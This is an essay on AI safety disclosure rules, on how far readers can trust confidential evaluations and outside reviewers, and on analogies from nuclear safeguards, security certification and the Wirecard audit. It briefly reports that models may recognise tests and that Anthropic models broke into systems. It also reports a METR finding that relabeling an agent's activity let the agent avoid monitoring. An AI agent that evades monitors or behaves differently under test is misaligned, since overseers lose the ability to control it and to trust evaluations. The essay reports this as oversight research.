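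OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major lab has identified, and cited the technical and independent reports the company had published, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He has a point about the other labs, since Anthropic has disclosed break-ins by its own models. If a company reports candidly to a regulator and the count it gave then appears in a lawsuit, it may report less candidly next time unless the law punishes that. This is a good reason to make such reports compulsory.

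Bonta also objected to the secrecy itself, writing that the true extent of the violations is unknown because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations". No court has ruled on any of these allegations.

If the case goes on, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, including the unredacted originals that SB 53 makes developers keep. The parties usually exchange sensitive documents under a protective order that bars them from publishing the material. Once a party files a document with the court to support its case, the public can generally read it unless the judge seals it. A developer can ask the judge to seal a document, but under rule 2.550 of the California Rules of Court, the judge must first find an overriding interest that would probably be harmed without sealing, and must seal no more than that interest requires.

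Under that test, the weapons questions in the virus example would almost certainly stay sealed, but an embarrassing email about skipping a safety check probably wouldn't.

Litigation is slow, though, and often ends in a settlement before the documents reach a courtroom. The direct penalties may also be modest. California seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so if a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000. The court could count differently, and the state's requests for an injunction and for OpenAI's profits from the alleged misconduct are far more threatening. Future audits could also provide evidence for such cases, because AB 1405 requires auditors to keep their reports and supporting documents for ten years, and plaintiffs can request them.

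The table shows what each set of rules provides once New York's act takes effect in January 2027. It omits Illinois because its audits don't begin until 2028.

| Jurisdiction | What the public sees | What the authority sees | What a reviewer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | The framework, a summary of risk assessments for each released model, reasons for redactions, and anonymised incident totals | Incident reports and summaries of internal-use assessments; more through a subpoena or lawsuit | Whatever the developer agrees to show; from 2029, registered auditors must tell the company what they couldn't see |
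| New York | The framework, and whatever the new oversight office reports | Incident reports within 72 hours, and other filings | Whatever the developer agrees to show |
| European Union | A summary of training content; shortened safety reports from Code signatories where necessary | Full Model Reports from Code signatories, incident reports, and documents or model access on demand | Access agreed with the developer under the Code; experts appointed by the Commission can get as far as source code |
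| United States (federal) | Whatever companies choose to publish under the Accord | Nothing under the Accord, though agencies can investigate under general laws | Whatever the company and its auditor agree |

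## How far should a reader believe a conclusion whose evidence is hidden?

Even under the strictest of these laws, the public mostly gets summaries, so readers still have to decide how much to believe. Suppose the developer in the virus example announces that its model gives an amateur no serious help, and the biologist endorses the announcement. Since almost any biologist would endorse the announcement if it were true, how much the endorsement should persuade readers depends on how likely this biologist would have been to endorse it if it were false.

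### What one endorsement is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes this exact. It's easiest to use with odds. A belief of 80% means odds of 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. The rule is:

odds after the endorsement = odds before it × (chance of endorsement if the claim is true ÷ chance of endorsement if the claim is false)

Suppose a reader thinks the developer's announcement is 80% likely to be true, and the biologist endorses 95% of true claims and 20% of false ones. The biologist's endorsement multiplies the odds that the announcement is true by 95/20, or 4.75. This raises them from 4:1 to 19:1, which is a probability of 95%.

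If the developer withheld the most worrying transcripts, false claims would look much more like true ones, and the biologist would endorse 60% of false claims. Dividing 95 by 60 gives about 1.6, so the odds would rise only to about 6.3 to 1, and belief would reach 86%. The endorsement would have less than half its earlier effect on the reader, although the biologist is just as honest and skilled and may publish the same sentence.

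A reviewer's strictness weakens an endorsement much less. If the biologist saw everything but was cautious and endorsed only 70% of true claims, an endorsement would still raise the reader's belief to 93%.

These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for AI reviewers. A reader can get a rough idea of them from a reviewer's record. METR, for example, publicly found one of Anthropic's arguments inadequate in May 2026, so it doesn't endorse everything. The reader's starting point also matters, so two reasonable people can read the same review and still disagree about the risk. Somebody who began at 50% would reach 83% after the better-informed endorsement and only 61% after the less-informed one.

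Even a reviewer who sees all the evidence may endorse many false claims if the tests are weak. A 2026 post by Redwood Research argues that current tests of whether models have harmful aims are less reliable than system cards and risk reports suggest, partly because the models probably recognise the tests. Redwood's Alex Mallen says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult" to make sure results are informative beyond the test settings. If he is right, giving the biologist the missing transcripts might not bring the 60% back down to 20%.

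### Shopping for an endorsement

Suppose the developer shows its evidence to three reviewers, who judge it independently. It publishes one endorsement, and confidentiality agreements keep the other reviewers quiet. If each reviewer refuses to endorse a false claim 80% of the time, all three refuse 51% of the time (0.8³), so 49% of false claims get at least one endorsement. Nearly all true claims do too. The endorsement now raises belief only to 89%, although readers see the same thing they would have seen if the developer had asked one reviewer.

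The table starts from a belief of 80% each time and assumes that the reviewers see all the evidence, except in the second row.

| What the reader knows | Chance of this if the claim is true | Chance of this if the claim is false | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only reviewer endorsed the claim | 95% | 20% | 95% |
| The only reviewer endorsed it without seeing the worst evidence | 95% | 60% | 86% |
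| At least one of three reviewers endorsed it | 99.99% | 49% | 89% |
| Exactly one of three endorsed it, and the other two refused | 0.7% | 38% | 7% |
| All three endorsed it | 86% | 0.8% | 99.8% |
| The only reviewer refused to endorse it | 5% | 80% | 20% |

Learning about two refusals would lower a reader's confidence in the conclusion from 89% to 7%. That is a strong reason to require developers to disclose every review they commission, including the ones they don't like.

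Something similar may have happened on LM Arena, a leaderboard that ranks chatbots by users' votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study described in BetaKit's *Cohere Labs head calls "unreliable" AI leaderboard rankings a "crisis" in the field*, claims that Meta privately tested 27 versions of Llama 4 before releasing a model that ranked high. It also claims that LM Arena let big developers retract poor scores. LM Arena denied treating anyone unfairly, said its policy on private testing had been public for a while, and listed what it called factual errors in the study. The arithmetic is similar for endorsements, although a leaderboard score isn't one. With 27 independent tries, a reviewer as good as the biologist would endorse a false claim at least once 99.8% of the time, so an endorsement would be almost no evidence that the claim was true.

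Reviewers from different organisations can still make the same mistakes. Ghanem and Al-Bander use a correlation to describe how far an AI auditor misses the same faults as the system it audits, and the same measure works for two reviewers. A correlation of 0 means their verdicts are independent, and 1 means they always agree. Suppose both reviewers use the same AI model to read the transcripts, and their verdicts have a correlation of 0.5. They would both endorse a false claim 12% of the time, instead of 4% if they were independent. Two endorsements would then raise belief to 97% instead of 99%, which leaves almost three times as much doubt. But a developer also gains less from trying a second reviewer who thinks like the first, because the second will often repeat the first one's refusal.

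### What silence means

Developers seldom announce that a reviewer refused to endorse a claim. Readers usually hear nothing, and they can infer little from that unless they knew a review was under way.

If developers secretly commission reviews of one claim in ten and publish only the endorsements, readers hear nothing about 90.5% of true claims and 98% of false ones. Because these rates are so close, the absence of an endorsement lowers a reader's belief in a claim only from 80% to 79%.

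Suppose the developer announces in March that the biologist will report by 1 June, and nothing has appeared by July. If one in five reports fails to appear for innocent reasons, such as illness or a dispute over fees, then the report will be missing for 24% of true claims and 84% of false ones. A reader's belief in the claim should therefore drop to 53%, even though the developer has published nothing unfavourable.

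The announcement has to name the reviewer, the question and the date. Otherwise the developer can drop the biologist, hire someone else and present that person's endorsement as the promised review.

GovAI discusses a contract clause that would let a developer block a review's findings while the public still learned the review's purpose and dates. GovAI warns that this could keep adverse findings from the public. A reader who knows that a developer blocked a report on its virus safeguards has good reason to suspect that the findings were adverse, but the danger is that most readers won't make that inference. GovAI also warns that saying only that a review occurred could create a false sense of security, if people take participation as evidence that the developer's practices were adequate.

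GovAI points out that developers who decide case by case when to hold a review can pick moments when they expect a good result. Readers may then see a deserved endorsement of this year's report and not notice that there is no review next year.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies on their commitment to let outsiders write reports independently and without suppression, and all 12 got 0%. Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised some editorial independence, so readers should give more weight to silence after an announced review of either company than they would have in 2025.

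### Should readers presume the worst?

According to a famous argument in economics, readers should presume the worst about anything a company withholds. The argument goes back to separate 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. Jin, Luca and Martin explain and test it in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (2015).

Imagine that five AI developers know how good their safeguards are, on a scale from 1 (terrible) to 5 (excellent), and that each has a different score. They can prove their scores for free or stay silent, but they can't lie. If all five stayed silent, readers would assume the average, 3, so the developers with a 4 and a 5 would publish. Readers would then know that the silent developers average 2, so the one with a 3 would publish. That would lower the average to 1.5, so the one with a 2 would publish. Readers would correctly conclude that the only silent developer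 has a 1.

Economists call this unravelling. If it worked reliably, society would hardly need disclosure laws, because companies would reveal everything except the very worst results on their own. It often fails, for several reasons that apply to AI:

- **Disclosure can be costly.** Publishing the virus questions would help attackers, and publishing evidence of risk invites lawsuits. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that just 4 of 13 companies tested for risks before release and reported the results upon release. It suggests that companies publish more about what their models can do because that helps to sell them, while reporting risks could increase their liability.
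- **Readers may not know what the company knows.** *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* shows that unravelling stops when the audience is unsure whether the speaker has the information at all. One of its examples is Alberto Gonzales, a former US attorney general, whose motives remained murky years after his statements. A developer that publishes no virus score may be hiding a bad one or may never have run the test.
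- **Companies may prefer not to find out.** A developer that expects demands for its results can avoid them by not testing. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, asks whether sellers will do too little testing, or too much, when testing and reporting cost them money.
- **Companies may also withhold good news.** Jin and colleagues mention a seller who fears that disclosing a good result today will make silence harder to explain when a later result is bad. A developer might also hide how cheaply it fixed a problem, in case a regulator asks for more.

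Readers can also be too trusting. Jin and colleagues had people play a disclosure game for 45 rounds, with a new anonymous partner and a randomly assigned role each time. The sender saw a number and could either report it truthfully or say nothing, and the receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when receivers guessed high. In theory, senders should have revealed every number except the lowest, and receivers should have taken silence to mean the lowest number.

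In practice, senders often withheld their numbers, and most receivers consistently guessed too high, many of them far above the average withheld number. They kept making this mistake even though they had played the sender themselves and knew why senders kept quiet. Readers of AI announcements probably guess no better, since they rarely find out later what a developer withheld.

Telling receivers how often senders had disclosed each number helped, but telling them the average of the disclosed numbers didn't. Telling receivers these rates also made senders disclose more. Someone could publish similar rates for AI, showing how often developers report good and bad results for each kind of test, but counting the unreported results would require access to confidential records.

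A reader should presume the worst only when the developer clearly has a result and could publish it harmlessly. If a developer says its model took a test of 200 questions about viruses but publishes no score, the reader should assume the score was bad. The reader should infer nothing from the unpublished questions, because a responsible developer would withhold them whatever the score.

Developers know which categories of hidden evidence readers excuse, so they have a reason to put embarrassing results into them. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) shows how companies can shield behaviour that is against the public interest by claiming that disclosure would reveal trade secrets or let people game a system. According to the paper, disclosure can also do real harm to society, so readers can't treat every such claim as an excuse.

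### Nuclear inspections

Nuclear inspectors have drawn public conclusions from confidential evidence for decades. Governments declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check the declarations on site. The agency publishes its conclusions but keeps most of the details secret, for commercial reasons and because some would help thieves or bomb makers.

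The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) makes stronger statements about countries that give it more access. In 2024, 137 countries had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol, which gives the agency more information and lets inspectors visit more places. For 75 of them, the IAEA concluded that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". For another 61, it drew a conclusion only about the material they had declared. The narrower conclusion doesn't imply suspicion. The EU said in a statement to the agency's board that the work needed for the broader conclusion was still ongoing in 63 countries.

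Some countries with very little nuclear material have old agreements that suspend the IAEA's right to inspect them. The agency no longer draws a conclusion about those countries, which is more honest than announcing that it found no problems.

A failure in Iraq showed why the difference between "all" and "declared" matters. In the 1980s, inspectors regularly checked the material that Iraq had declared and reported nothing wrong, while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere. The world learned its scale only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and had to accept much more intrusive inspections. The agency created the additional protocol in response. Iran also hid an enrichment plant at Natanz until an exiled opposition group revealed it in 2002.

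The IAEA now says openly when it can't give assurance. Its head warned that unless Iran helped to resolve outstanding questions, the agency "will not be in a position to provide assurance" that the country's nuclear programme was exclusively peaceful. Iran has since refused access to sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. Space War's *UN nuclear watchdog raises 'proliferation' fears over Iran sites* reports that nobody outside Iran can say what happened to about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. According to a confidential IAEA report described in ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026), inspectors couldn't inspect the affected facilities.

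An AI reviewer could publish a similar list of developers, with "no conclusion" as a possible entry. Readers would then know that the reviewer does not simply endorse every developer that gives it access. However, AI reviewers have a weaker right to access than the nuclear agency, because they mostly depend on an invitation, while the agency's right to inspect comes from treaties.

### Security certificates

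Common Criteria is an international standard for certifying the security of products such as smart-card chips and operating systems. The manufacturer pays a licensed laboratory to test the product. A national certification body reviews the laboratory's detailed report before issuing a certificate, but the report normally stays confidential. The public gets the certificate, a summary, and some version of the security target, a document that sets out what the product should protect and under which assumptions.

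People who read only an evaluation's certificate can badly misunderstand it. Microsoft obtained a certificate for Windows 2000 in 2002, at a level that sounded impressive. But the evaluation assumed a well-managed group of users who weren't hostile, an assumption that doesn't hold on the internet.

Testers can also miss flaws. In 2017, researchers at Masaryk University and their colleagues found that certified chips from the manufacturer Infineon were generating weak cryptographic keys. They noticed a pattern in the public keys that the chips produced, and so found the flaw without needing the confidential reports. Estonia then had to suspend the digital certificates on about 760,000 identity cards. In 2024, Thomas Roche of the security company NinjaLab revealed another flaw in Infineon's software. By NinjaLab's count, the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations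 at the highest levels.

Even if each of those 80 evaluations had a 90% chance of missing the flaw, the chance of all of them missing it would be only about one in 4,600 if they were independent. So they can't have been close to independent. The laboratories probably looked for similar problems in similar ways, and more evaluations of that kind would have added very little assurance.

Outsiders caught both flaws because they could buy the products and study them. They can do the same with a released AI model, but not with one that a developer uses only internally.

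### Restricted statistics

Statistical agencies hide individual records to protect people's privacy. In the United States, approved researchers can analyse many of these records in secure centres, and officials check that the results researchers take away don't identify anyone. The officials don't vouch for the researchers' conclusions. But another researcher can apply for the same records and repeat the analysis, so a mistake has a decent chance of being found.

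Applying for access to restricted data can take months, so a French organisation called cascad offers a quicker check. Its reviewers can get access to the data, run the researchers' code on it, and certify whether it reproduces the published numbers. The certificate doesn't cover whether the researchers asked a sensible question or chose a good method. A reviewer of an AI test could offer the same limited check, and developers would find it hard to object.

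Altering evidence to protect confidentiality can also make it less accurate. In 2010, Trent Alexander, Michael Davern and Betsey Stevenson reported errors in samples of individual records that the US Census Bureau had published for researchers. The Bureau had changed some details so that nobody could be identified, but it had applied the method wrongly. For people aged 65 and over, estimates from the samples differed by as much as 15% from the Bureau's published totals. The researchers found the problem by comparing the samples with those totals, since both came from the same hidden records.

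AI developers could publish several totals from each confidential test, such as results by task, by date and by grader. If the totals don't agree, readers will know that something is wrong without seeing any transcripts.

### Wirecard's bank balances

The auditing firm EY approved the accounts of Wirecard, a German payments company, for about a decade. In June 2020, Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion supposedly held in bank accounts in Asia probably didn't exist. It filed for insolvency within days.

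The public couldn't see Wirecard's bank records and relied on EY to check them. The Financial Times reported that for years EY didn't ask a bank in Singapore directly whether it held large sums for Wirecard. EY relied instead on documents and screenshots from a trustee and from Wirecard. The fraud collapsed when two banks in the Philippines, where Wirecard then claimed to keep the money, said the documents about its accounts were false.

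A company faking a €1.9 billion balance is almost as likely to produce a screenshot of it as a company that has the money. By Bayes' rule, the screenshots should therefore hardly change anybody's belief. A real bank is very unlikely to confirm directly that it holds money it doesn't hold, so its reply would have been much stronger evidence than even many screenshots.

EY had legal duties, well-known expertise and access to Wirecard's books, and investors reasonably took its approval as strong evidence. They couldn't see that EY would have approved the accounts whether or not the money existed. Financial Times reporters had been publishing doubts since 2015, later with help from a whistleblower from Wirecard's Singapore office. Germany's financial regulator responded in 2019 by temporarily banning bets against Wirecard's shares and filing a criminal complaint against two of the reporters.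 A special investigation by another firm, KPMG, then failed to verify important parts of the business. In 2023, Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of companies such as listed firms and banks.

An AI reviewer who accepts transcripts chosen by the developer is in much the same position as EY, which reportedly relied on screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee when auditing Wirecard's cash. Readers should therefore check whether the report says who supplied the evidence and whether the reviewer confirmed it with anyone else.

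### Do reviewers mainly lend developers credibility?

Some critics of the AI industry think outside evaluation does more harm than good. Developers choose the reviewer, the questions and the access, and they may not invite back reviewers who annoy them. NPR describes the relationship as a lopsided power dynamic. The critics say the developer can tell the public that independent experts have examined its models while giving up very little in exchange.

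Brundage and colleagues, who want more auditing, cite research from several industries showing that audits make an organisation's claims seem more credible than self-reporting alone does. They add that a favourable audit could help a company defend itself in court. Those benefits don't obviously depend on the quality of the audit. Wirecard, for example, benefited from favourable audits for years while its accounts were fraudulent.

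The critics also think evaluation reverses the burden of proof. If a company wants to build something that might kill a great many people, they argue, it should have to prove that this is safe. Instead, outsiders have to prove that a particular model is dangerous, and the company carries on until they do. Even an accurate report that this year's model can't help make a virus may make the public complacent about next year's.

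Critics also worry that evaluation distracts people from regulation. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that evaluators have gained outsized importance because the federal government isn't pushing for regulation. President Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing". Some critics compare relying on self-policing to asking the biggest banks to protect everyone from a financial crisis.

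The best argument for outside review is that reviewers find real problems the developer would otherwise have missed. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. One flaw METR found, according to GovAI, was that the system monitored only activity labeled as coming from Claude Code. Changing a single setting relabeled an agent's activity and let the agent avoid monitoring entirely. Finding this flaw was useful even if Anthropic also gets some good publicity from the review.

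A review can make a conclusion more credible without misleading anyone. If it justifies raising belief from 80% to 86%, and readers raise it to 86%, nobody has deceived them. They are misled if they raise it to 95% because the press release didn't mention the missing transcripts. That is a good reason to demand better statements of what reviewers saw, but not to do without reviewers, since readers would then have only the developer's word.

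The reply on the burden of proof is weaker. A reviewer can put the burden back on the developer by saying that the developer's argument fails, as METR did in May, but the developer can usually release its model anyway. Defenders of evaluation answer, correctly, that lawmakers can't require good tests until somebody knows how to run them. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 would be much harder to carry out if reviewers hadn't practised on developers who volunteered. But an audit requirement alone doesn't stop a developer from releasing a model after a bad result, so the critics are right that evaluation can't replace rules about what happens next.
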